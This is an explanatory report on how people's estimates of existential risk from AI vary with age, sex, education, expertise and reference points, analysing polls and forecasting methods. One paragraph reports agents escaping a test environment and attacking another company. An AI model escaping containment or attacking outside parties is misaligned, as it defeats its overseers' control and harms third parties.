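# How Estimates of AI Risk Vary with Age, Education, Experience and Reference Points

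## What is being estimated, and what counts as a personal factor

For several years, AI researchers, company heads and pollsters have tried to estimate the chance that AI will lead to disaster for humanity. They mostly mean an existential catastrophe from AI, which is human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability of such a catastrophe. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* follows the New York Times in tracing the term to a Boston programmer in 2009, and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularizing it.

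Estimates of AI risk range from effectively zero, for Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, to 99%, for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Both men are specialists with access to the same papers. Many of the figures repeated in the press lie in between. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) gives about 20% for Elon Musk, 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, likens the odds of extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

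Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's figure as the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". A collapse from which survivors rebuild would count as such a catastrophe, but not as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even an event that kills billions falls short of extinction if some people live. The time period matters as much as the outcome. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the odds of extinction within the next decade above 10%. Many other figures have no deadline, which is why PauseAI's *List of p(doom)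 values* comes with a warning about comparing them.

The same person can also give different estimates while their education and profession stay the same, as Hinton has. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* (If Anyone Builds It) quotes him in 2024 putting his personal estimate of the risk above 50%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) cites a later BBC interview in which he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

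### Four outcomes that surveys run together

A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI of a stated level will arrive. It is separate from their probability of catastrophe, or P(doom), even if many people hold both an early timeline and a high P(doom). The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, but definitions differ between surveys. Field's definition requires AI to outperform the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The news site Cybernews used a less demanding definition in October 2026, when it asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc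 al AI* (2026). Only 9.7% of the sample expected an extremely negative long-run effect on humanity, so more than half of those who said AGI already exists cannot have expected such an effect.

Concern is how worried respondents say they are, not a probability estimate. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, reports in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that 56% of 1,007 likely US voters were more concerned than excited about the growth of AI in June 2026. A voter could be in that group because of jobs or electricity bills, without having considered extinction. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that what people think about AI, how they feel about it and what they do about it may not match, and that researchers have mostly measured what people think. They report that across 189 public opinion studies, 88% of the questions concerned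 beliefs or knowledge, 4% feelings and 7% behaviour.

Political priority is how highly a person ranks an issue against other issues. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll that measured both political priority and expectations of extinction in the same people. The poll surveyed 3,008 registered US voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. The 27% is a share of voters, not a P(doom). A quarter of all voters called extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. If the two answers were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 1.6%, which is 27% of 6%. Rounding makes such small figures imprecise, but on the published numbers, a voter's view of extinction barely helped predict whether that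 voter would rank AI near the top.

"Don't care" in the headline overstates the data, though. With only two slots, a voter who thinks extinction is likely in her grandchildren's time may still rank rent and health care above it. Specialists can also give AI risk lower priority because they think the danger is distant. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments people make in debates on AI risk, records speakers who say that AGI is far off or of uncertain date and conclude that the subject should not dominate today's priorities. That conclusion does not imply a lower estimate of the risk. Priority can also rise from a low base. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more importance over the past year than any other.

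Polls can differ widely even on a single outcome. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025 how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely. That is nearly double The Argument's 27%. The polls differ in date and population as well as phrasing, so phrasing alone cannot explain the gap. Phrasing is part of what researchers call the elicitation format, which is how a question collects an answer, including its wording, order, scale and examples.

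### Personal factors, reference points and reasons

A personal factor is a fact about the forecaster, such as age, schooling, job, life history, temperament or social circle. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that climate change had until recently been his "anxiety of choice" and that he had thought much less about extinction from AI. His habits of worry give no information about AI, but they could still have shaped his estimate.

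A reference point is the comparison from which a person starts an estimate, such as an earlier technology or the odds of a familiar event. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes some forecasters who gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, and others who started from the tendency of sweeping changes to be slow. A forecaster who then counts how often something has happened in a chosen class of past cases gets a base rate. Comparisons also affect how people interpret a finished estimate. Axios observes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while almost nobody would board a plane at those odds.

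An evidence-based reason is a claim about AI or the world that other people can check and that carries the same weight whoever makes it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to investigators cited by SMARTmania, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Someone who raises their risk estimate because of this incident has an evidence-based reason, and a sceptic can study the same incident and dispute how much it proves.

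One fact can be both a personal factor and a source of reasons. A domain expert, a person who works on the subject being forecast, may have spent ten years building AI systems. Those years gave her a salary, like-minded colleagues and perhaps a need to feel that the work was worth doing. They also taught her which failures engineers fix quickly and which ones keep coming back. In a recent series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her, SMARTmania reports. Her pay is not a reason to ignore what she has seen at work. It makes sense to ask her about it, because others can assess an observation she describes without relying on her judgement. Whatever she cannot describe is either skill that is hard to put into words or her career's influence on her views, and these are hard to tell apart from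 outside. With luck, the conversation reaches a crux, a question whose answer would change her forecast substantially.

### Averages, gaps and samples

Many estimates of AI risk are low and a minority are very high, which pulls the mean above the median. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked, and the mean is their total divided by the number of people. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 5% and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is just over 16%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers gave a probability for AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. One journalist could therefore report 5% and another 16% from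 the same data. The median describes a typical researcher, while the mean also depends on how high the highest answers are. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive can be skewed in the same way. In an early survey described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), experts chose years from a menu running from 2012 to 5000. Their dates for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081, since a few answers in the far future can raise a mean by decades.

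Two things are associated when they vary together. One causes the other only if changing it would change the other, and a survey taken at one moment rarely shows whether it would. Field found that the specialists least familiar with the concepts of AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps reading about those concepts makes people worry, or people who already worry read about them. An experimenter who assigns readings at random can distinguish these explanations, because prior worry then doesn't affect who reads what.

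There may also be a confounder, a third factor that influences both the personal factor and the estimate and so makes them move together. For example, a job at a safety organisation teaches the vocabulary and surrounds a person with worried colleagues, so vocabulary and worry rise together even if neither affects the other. Age is also hard to isolate. A 70-year-old and a 25-year-old in the same poll differ in how old they are (an age effect) and in the years in which they grew up (a cohort effect), and a single poll cannot separate the two. Repeating the poll ten years later adds a third difference, the year of asking (a period effect).

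A selection effect is a pattern that arises from who enters a group or answers a survey. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered almost the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023, and its median before the event fell between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists self-selection among the likely causes of the difference between the two groups' answers, along with changed wording, the use of answer ranges instead of exact numbers, and the more than two years between the surveys. People who come to hear about extinction are more likely to be worried already. Expert groups are selected too, since few people spend a career on a danger they think is imaginary. Superforecasters are also a selected group. They are generalists who earned the title through top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments with short-range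 questions.

### What a probability can mean without a precedent

Weather forecasters can be tested on their record, because rain should follow about one in ten of the forecasts that give it a 10% chance. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested political and economic experts in the same way, by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. As Harford notes, waiting is less satisfactory when the forecast is the death of all humans, since nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock's newer work includes forecasts of smaller AI disasters, starting at a thousand deaths or a billion pounds of damage, which survivors could check. Survival would not show whether an estimate of extinction risk was right either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that humanity could go extinct despite a low estimate or survive despite a high one. Some speakers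 in *Why They Disagree* conclude that any P(doom) is meaningless, because a valid probability needs past occurrences and a known mechanism.

The usual reply is that P(doom) expresses a degree of belief rather than a measured frequency. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines it as a subjective probability and notes that there is no standard method for calculating it. A person's degree of belief starts from a prior, the probability they held before weighing a given body of evidence. Because there is no track record to correct it, a prior can last a long time.

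Lohn objects less to guessing than to expressing the guess as a single number. He distinguishes randomness, such as not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the faces. Suppose someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those faces, 1/3 is a fair guess at the probability of rolling a star. The extent to which the evidence supports a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6, because only one of the six faces certainly has one. The extent to which the evidence leaves a star possible, which he calls Plausibility, is 4/6, because only two faces are known to be blank. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is ignorance, and he thinks ignorance makes up most of the uncertainty about AI risk.

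Under this scheme, two experts can both say 25% and mean very different things. One may leave nothing unknown, putting 25% of the weight on catastrophe and 75% against it. Another may put 0.1% on catastrophe and 0.3% against it, and leave 99.6% as unknown. The probability is the same because the ratio is one to three in both cases, but only the second expert thinks catastrophe almost entirely plausible, since she puts so little weight against it. Similarly, forecasters whose probabilities differ 250-fold, as those of two groups in one study did, could agree exactly on the evidence for catastrophe and differ over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody had asked them about this, so we don't know whether they do.

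Lohn concedes that the weights in this scheme are still guesses, and that the results depend heavily on what one assumes about the weight an expert leaves unstated. In his example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the rest of each expert's weight is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because neither puts any weight against catastrophe. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will come, the combined figure falls to 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine the weights.

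Still, the die shows how a forecaster's history can affect an estimate. Forecasters have to guess what is on the unseen faces because the evidence doesn't show it. Someone who has mostly handled dice with stars will tend to imagine more stars, and someone used to blanks will imagine blanks, without either making a mistake in logic. If Lohn is right about how many faces remain unseen in the case of AI, forecasters' careers and favourite comparisons could affect their estimates a lot, though less as people learn more about the systems themselves.

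## Age: national polls and the record of past predictions

Age is the easiest personal factor to examine first because pollsters routinely record it. Which age group worries more about AI depends on the question. In national polls taken within four months of each other in 2023, younger Americans worried far more than older ones about AI ending humanity, while older Americans were more uneasy about AI in daily life.

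### Extinction and daily life in 2023

The extinction result comes from the polling company YouGov, which ran two surveys in April 2023. In the first, 20,810 US adults rated how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The preceding question had mentioned technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have primed people to worry. So YouGov redesigned the survey and gave it to 1,000 US adult citizens between 7 and 11 April.

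In the new version, respondents first rated how likely humanity was to end within 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and how much that concerned them, whatever the cause. They then considered AI alongside eight other possible causes. The 10% who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity skipped the question about concern over AI. The total was again 46%.

In this second poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. YouGov's margin of error for the whole sample was about 3 points. Even if each of these age groups had only 150 respondents, its margin would be about 8 points, so chance can't explain the 30-point gap.

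Younger adults were also more concerned than older adults about climate change, asteroid impact, alien invasion, an act of God and a global inability to have children, and these age gaps were about as large as the one for AI. Young people don't obviously know more about asteroids than older people do, so a general tendency to worry about extinction fits the pattern better than any special knowledge of AI.

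Young and old were equally likely to be concerned about nuclear weapons and world war, so the young aren't more concerned about every threat. This also counts against the simple explanation that older people are less concerned about the other threats because they expect to die before anything happens. That expectation should make them less concerned about nuclear war too, unless they think it could come much sooner than the other threats.

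Careless answers could account for part of the gap. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, and if its younger members click at random more often, they will inflate reported concern about causes that few people take seriously, such as alien invasion. But two of the four answers on the scale count as concern, so random clicking alone would produce at most about 50%, below the 60% of young adults who are concerned about AI.

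Younger adults also thought extinction was more likely. Of those under 30, 30% said humanity was at least somewhat likely to end within the next decade, compared with 13% of those 65 and over. For concern about extinction from any cause, the figures were 62% and 29%. YouGov concludes that the young differ from the old more in concern than in perceived likelihood. That is true in percentage points, with a gap of 33 for concern and 17 for likelihood, but young adults were a little over twice as likely as the oldest group to give either answer. The narrowing of the likelihood gap at longer time horizons supports YouGov's conclusion better, since the question about concern had no deadline. The age difference probably reflects partly how much extinction bothers people and partly how soon they expect it.

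A national survey by Pew Research Center found the opposite age pattern that same summer. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 42% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, against 61% of those 65 and over. The question, printed in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), is about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" and doesn't mention extinction.

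To answer Pew's question, people also have to weigh concern against excitement. In 2023, 17% of adults under 30 were more excited than concerned, compared with 4% of those 65 and over. A young enthusiast who also fears extinction might answer "equally concerned and excited", and so not count towards the 42%. Her excitement wouldn't have affected her answer in YouGov's poll. The two results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, and Pew's 61% doesn't show that older Americans have a higher P(doom).

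Even questions about harm to humanity as a whole can give different age patterns. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* describes an earlier Quinnipiac University poll in which 54% of Americans thought AI would threaten humanity and 31% thought it would help. Quinnipiac's analyst said the youngest Americans were the exception to this pessimism. Respondents were choosing between help and threat, so someone who expects AI to help on balance could choose "help" and still worry about a small chance that it kills everyone.

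### Age differences in 2026

YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US adult citizens the extinction question between 31 March and 2 April 2026. It found that 45% were very or somewhat concerned, one point lower than in 2023. Concern may still have fallen among the young and risen among the old, leaving the total almost unchanged.

The total was much higher in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, where 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording is easier to agree with than one about the end of the human race, and the poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. Neither total can confirm or refute the 2023 age pattern, so the 60% and 30% are best quoted with their date.

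Answers to other AI questions in 2026 polls did not all vary with age in the same way. When YouGov let people select any number of feelings about advances in AI, the share choosing "concerned" rose steadily with age, from 39% of those under 30 to 53% of those 65 and over, and the share choosing "cautious" rose from 45% to 63%. "Scared" hardly varied, at 20% in the youngest group and 24% in the oldest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier survey released in March under the same title, found that general concern about AI was almost flat across generations, but younger people were the most pessimistic about jobs. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two national surveys in which younger adults were also more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country.

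| Question (2026) | Poll | Youngest adults | Oldest adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticked "concerned" in a list of feelings about AI | YouGov, March–April | 39% | 53% |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | McClain and Park, June | 55% | 59% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 78% | 82% |
| Expect negative effects on society | YouGov, March–April | 44% | 44% |
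| Expect a negative impact on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 47% | 30% |
| Expect fewer jobs in the US over 20 years | McClain and Park, June | 73% | 63% |
| Expect fewer job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 81% | 66% |

The age groups are 18–29 and 65+, except in the Quinnipiac rows, which compare Generation Z (born 1997–2008) with Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964). Among the Silent Generation, who are older than Baby Boomers, 72% were concerned and 57% expected fewer job opportunities.

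Older adults felt more negative about AI than younger adults did, or about equally negative. But younger adults were usually more negative about what they expected AI to do, and never less so. This fits the warning from Dreksler and colleagues that people's thoughts and feelings about AI may not match.

Two polls can also disagree about age when they ask nearly the same question. YouGov found that the youngest and oldest adults were equally likely to expect negative effects on society. In Annenberg's first survey, which ended less than two weeks before YouGov's began, 53% of the youngest adults expected negative effects, compared with 32% of the oldest. Annenberg asked about the United States over the next ten years, whereas YouGov asked about society with no time limit. Annenberg also used a probability-based panel, which selects members at random instead of letting them sign up. Because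 both the wording and the sampling differed, there is no way to tell which caused the disagreement.

Sampling error is unlikely to be the main cause of Annenberg's gap. Its summer survey had 213 respondents under 30 and 289 aged 65 and over. After allowing for the survey's weighting, the 17-point gap between these groups has a margin of error of about 11 points, so its direction is probably right even though its size is quite uncertain.

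### Six years of Pew surveys

Pew has asked about concern and excitement over AI six times since 2021. The table shows the percentage of each age group who were more concerned than excited, and the gap in percentage points between the youngest and oldest groups.

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 | 12 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 | 16 |
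| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 | 19 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 | 20 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 | 9 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 | 4 |

Between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group, so the gap between young and old barely changed. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than two weeks before the December survey, so the spread of chatbots is a plausible cause of the rise, but the polling data aren't enough to test this.

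Between 2024 and June 2026, concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% to 55%, while concern among those 65 and over was 59% at both dates, so the gap between the two groups narrowed from 20 points to 4. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%, which made them the least concerned group and meant that concern no longer rose with age.

The last gap of 4 points may be due to chance. Pew's margin of error was 1.8 points for all 3,488 respondents, but it would be nearly 5 points for a group that made up a seventh of the sample. A fall of 16 points is much harder to attribute to chance.

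The 2021 survey also used different wording, which makes comparisons with 2021 a little less reliable. It described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognizing speech or pictures, and then asked about the increased use of these programs. The change in wording probably had little effect, because total concern was 37% with the old wording and 38% with the new wording a year later. It does not affect the comparison between 2024 and 2026.

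### Age, period and cohort

An age gap like Pew's could be an age effect or a cohort effect. One poll isn't enough to tell which, because all the 25-year-olds in it, for example, belong to the same generation and can't be compared with 25-year-olds from another.

Two explanations fit the 12-point gap of 2021 equally well, if the gap is simplified to the difference between a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old. People may become more wary of new technology as they get older, by about a quarter of a point a year, so that the 25-year-old will be as concerned at 70 as today's 70-year-olds are. Or people who grew up with computers may be calmer about AI for life, and she will never become that concerned.

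Repeating the poll brings in period effects, which create a new difficulty. Suppose that concern depends on age, survey year and birth year in straight lines:

concern = a × age + p × year + c × birth year

Here a, p and c are the points of concern added by each extra year of age, each later survey year and each later birth year. Because age minus survey year plus birth year is always zero, adding the same number to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, if people became one point more concerned with every birthday and nothing else affected concern, the poll results would be the same as if ageing had no effect, everyone became one point more concerned each calendar year, and people from each birth year were one point less concerned than those born the year before. No number of repeated polls can distinguish the two. Researchers have to add an assumption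 that doesn't come from the polls, such as that one of the three trends is zero.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady linear trends. The gap between the under-30s and the over-65s fell from 20 points to 4. An effect of age that stayed the same every year can't explain this fall on its own, because both groups cover the same ages in every survey.

It also rules out a fixed difference between generations. The group aged 18 to 29 spans 12 birth years. The 2024 and 2026 surveys were 22 months apart, so about two of those birth years left the group, two new ones joined and ten stayed. Suppose nobody changed their mind, and the birth years were equal in size and equally concerned in 2024. For concern in the group to rise from 39% to 55%, 135% of the newcomers would have to be concerned, which is impossible. Even if nobody in the two departing years had been concerned, 96% of the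 newcomers would have to be.

Many young adults must therefore have changed their minds between 2024 and 2026, and more of them moved towards concern than away from it. Annenberg's figures also suggest that views of AI aren't settled early in life. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and the correlation between their two answers on AI's expected impact on the country was 0.64. A correlation of 1 would mean the first answer perfectly predicted the second. Some of the gap between 0.64 and 1 comes from careless or hurried answers, but some may come from real changes of mind.

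Worry about jobs is an obvious candidate for what affected the young more than the old between 2024 and 2026. Over those two years, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%, while the share among those 65 and over rose from 58% to 63%. People starting a career have more working years at stake than people who have retired. But expectations about jobs can't explain everything in Pew's series. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 69% to 72%, while general concern fell by 9 points.

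The series also cannot show yet whether the new worry reflects a stage of life or a generation. If today's under-30s are still unusually concerned in their late thirties, while the next set of young adults is calmer, that would suggest a cohort effect. If today's under-30s calm down once they have settled careers, and the next set is just as anxious as they were, that would suggest an effect of being young while AI is changing the job market.

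This trend is in general concern, and it doesn't show that fears of extinction have changed in the same way. It does suggest that an age gap can go out of date quickly. Pew's gap shrank by 16 points in under two years, and YouGov's 30-point gap comes from a single poll in April 2023.

### Why younger dissenters disagree

In May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It then recruited a new online sample of 1,101 US adults and asked them to say whether they agreed and explain why in their own words. Of these, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their explanations into themes.

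The most common theme, in 36% of these explanations, was that other problems mattered more. Climate change came up especially often. Younger dissenters gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%), while older dissenters were somewhat more likely to deny that AI would cause extinction at all (28.4% versus 19.1%). So a young person who rejects the statement may still think AI could end humanity, but expect something else to do serious damage first. Respondents also had a reason to make comparisons, since the statement itself compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

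The researchers split the dissenters at their median age of 30, so the study compares people in their twenties with an "older" group that includes everyone above 30. It therefore can't explain the gap between YouGov's youngest and oldest respondents. The sample also wasn't weighted to match the US population.

The age difference on other priorities is also more reliable than the one on denying extinction. Rethink Priorities looked for differences after collecting the data, without a prediction to test, and the more themes researchers compare, the more likely they are to find a difference by luck. The report describes eight themes, so keeping the chance of any false alarm across them at about 5% requires a p-value below roughly 0.006 for each result. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups don't really differ.) The finding on other priorities meets that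 threshold, with a p-value of 0.0027, but the finding on denying extinction doesn't, at 0.048. Rethink Priorities also explored other demographic groupings, which makes the proper threshold even stricter, and it recommends confirming the result in a larger sample.

Rethink Priorities warns that respondents may have made up their reasons after reacting to the statement. The same general dislike of alarming claims could lead a 25-year-old to say "climate change is more urgent" and a 60-year-old to say "that's science fiction."

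### The Maes-Garreau claim

Age could also affect forecasts of when AI will arrive. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, a founder of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people tend to predict that a technology they long for will arrive just before they die. He named the idea after the MIT researcher Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Maes had noticed that colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers expected this to become possible when they were about 70.

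If the same is true of AI, older forecasters should give earlier timelines because they have fewer years left to live. Their P(doom) need not differ, although an earlier timeline leaves more time for a catastrophe within any fixed period, such as the next 20 years.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the Maes-Garreau claim in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). They used a collection of 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI. They estimated the year each predictor could expect to die and subtracted it from the year that person had predicted for AI, so a negative result means the predictor expected AI within their own lifetime. The claim implies that results cluster just below zero.

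Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster; the differences were spread over decades. They did find that more than a third of predictions placed AI about 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts showed much the same pattern.

That regularity can look like the Maes-Garreau effect. Suppose everyone expects to live to 85 and predicts AI in 20 years, without considering their own death. A 60-year-old would predict that AI will arrive when he is 80, five years before his expected death, which looks like wishful thinking. A 35-year-old would look like a counterexample, because her predicted date falls 30 years before her expected death. A sample of mostly 60-year-olds would therefore seem to confirm the effect, so a test needs predictors of many ages.

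The collection of published predictions probably also contains too few distant dates, because people who think AI is 200 years away have little reason to write articles about it and editors have little reason to print them. Many of the original statements were vague, so turning them into a single year took judgement, and the predictors meant different things by human-level AI. The motive in Kelly's story applies only to people who hope AI will save them. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might prefer it to arrive after her own death, so in a collection that mixes hopeful and fearful predictors, their biases could cancel out. The absence of a cluster is good evidence against a strong and universal effect, but a weaker bias in some forecasters could have gone unnoticed.

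The test also becomes less informative as forecast dates get closer. In 2026, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 85 expects to die in 2081, and a 70-year-old who expects the same lifespan expects to die in 2041. Suppose both badly want to see advanced AI, and each shifts a forecast earlier only if the evidence points to a date after their own death. If the evidence points to 2060, the 30-year-old says 2060 and the 70-year-old says about 2040. The 20-year gap between their answers would reveal the 70-year-old's bias.

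Now suppose the evidence points to 2033. The 30-year-old and the 70-year-old both expect to be alive then, so both say 2033. The 70-year-old's wish is as strong as before, but it no longer affects his answer. A researcher who compared the two forecasts would find no age difference and might wrongly conclude that the wish didn't exist. A stricter version of the claim, in which everyone picks a date just before their own death, would still be testable, because under it the 30-year-old would say 2080. But it is hard to see why someone eager for AI would predict it almost 50 years later than the evidence suggests.

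When predicted dates are near, the bias could show only in forecasters who have very few years left to live or who think the evidence points to a much later date than most people do. The 22.3% of researchers in the Cybernews survey who said that AGI already exists couldn't show it at any age, because they have no future arrival date to shift.

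## Sex, education, politics and country in national polls

In most polls, women are more negative about AI than men. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports on an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in the UK. In that survey, 18% of women agreed that AI is positive for humanity and 44% disagreed, compared with 30% and 35% of men. The rest were neutral or unsure.

University students were much more positive about AI than the general public, but the gap between the sexes was no smaller. Among students, 52% of men and just under 40% of women thought AI was positive for humanity. Mothers of children under 30 were also more likely than fathers to worry about AI's effect on their children's careers (56% versus 43%).

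American polls have similar gaps. In a Quinnipiac University poll released in March 2026, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that 36% of men in California, but only 18% of women, expected AI to improve the state's economy. *Beyond Positive Response Rates*, however, found only modest differences between men and women in attitudes to AI at work across the 27 countries of the European Union.

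None of these questions was about extinction, but Rethink Priorities asked about it in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 US adults. It estimated that 9% of the population thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The only demographic difference it describes when discussing those answers is age. This is weak evidence that sex and education mattered less, because it doesn't say how large their effects were.

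Men and women clearly differed on other questions in the same poll. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause in some AI research, while women were more in favour of federal regulation and expected more harm from AI. But women were more doubtful that AI would ever become more intelligent than people. Most arguments for extinction risk depend on AI reaching that level, so women's greater support for a pause probably didn't come from a higher P(doom). Rethink Priorities also found that daily worry about AI was less strongly associated with expecting extinction than with expecting AI to do more harm than good.

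### Risk aversion and exposure to job loss

In a *PNAS Nexus* study, Borwein, Magistro and colleagues looked for the causes of the sex gap. According to The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*, they surveyed 3,049 Canadians and Americans in November 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38.

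Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports this as women being about 11% more likely to think the risks outweigh the benefits. But 11% is the difference between two average ratings, not between two shares of people. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the same answers were numbered from 1 to 11, the difference would be 9%. It is clearer to say that women rated the risk half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and that both averages were slightly below the midpoint.

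The researchers also offered respondents a hypothetical choice between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the certain payment is a sign of risk aversion. More women than men chose it. Men and women who preferred the gamble gave AI similar ratings, and a clear sex gap appeared only among the risk-averse.

Exposure to job loss seemed to matter too. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues mainly used education to measure it, assuming that people with more schooling adapt more easily. Less educated respondents thought AI was riskier, and among people without a university education, women's jobs were more exposed to automation than men's. But highly educated women still thought AI was riskier than equally educated men did, so exposure measured this way can't explain the whole gender gap.

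In a separate experiment, participants read about an employer considering generative AI. The stated chance that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed ranged from 30% to 100%. At 30%, women's average support for adopting it was 2.63 out of 5, and men's was 2.98. When the job gains were certain, the gap disappeared. Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap therefore seems to be about aversion to uncertainty.

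Women's reaction to the likely loss of jobs could explain the result just as well as a reaction to uncertainty. Cutting the chance of job gains from 100% to 30% makes the outcome worse as well as less certain, and a 30% chance is less uncertain than a 50% chance. An experiment could separate the two explanations by changing the uncertainty while keeping the expected number of jobs the same.

Risk aversion also affects how much a person minds a given chance of harm, not how large she thinks the chance is. If it causes most of the sex gap, the gap should be widest on questions about concern and pausing AI, and narrowest on questions that ask for a probability. Rethink Priorities' results fit this pattern, but a proper test would need probability estimates from the same men and women who were offered the gamble.

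### The white male effect

Women are more wary than men of several other technologies. In their 2019 report for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe point out that American women were more likely than men to think genetically modified food unsafe, and to oppose fracking and new nuclear power plants. So at least part of the gap between women and men over AI may not be specific to AI.

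Risk researchers have studied this wider pattern since the 1990s as the "white male effect". In 1994 James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz reported that white American men rated a range of hazards as less risky than white women and non-white men and women did. Most of the difference came from about 30% of the white men, who thought the risks were very low. This group tended to be better educated, better paid and more conservative than other respondents. Biological differences between men and women don't explain this well, because non-white men didn't share the low ratings.

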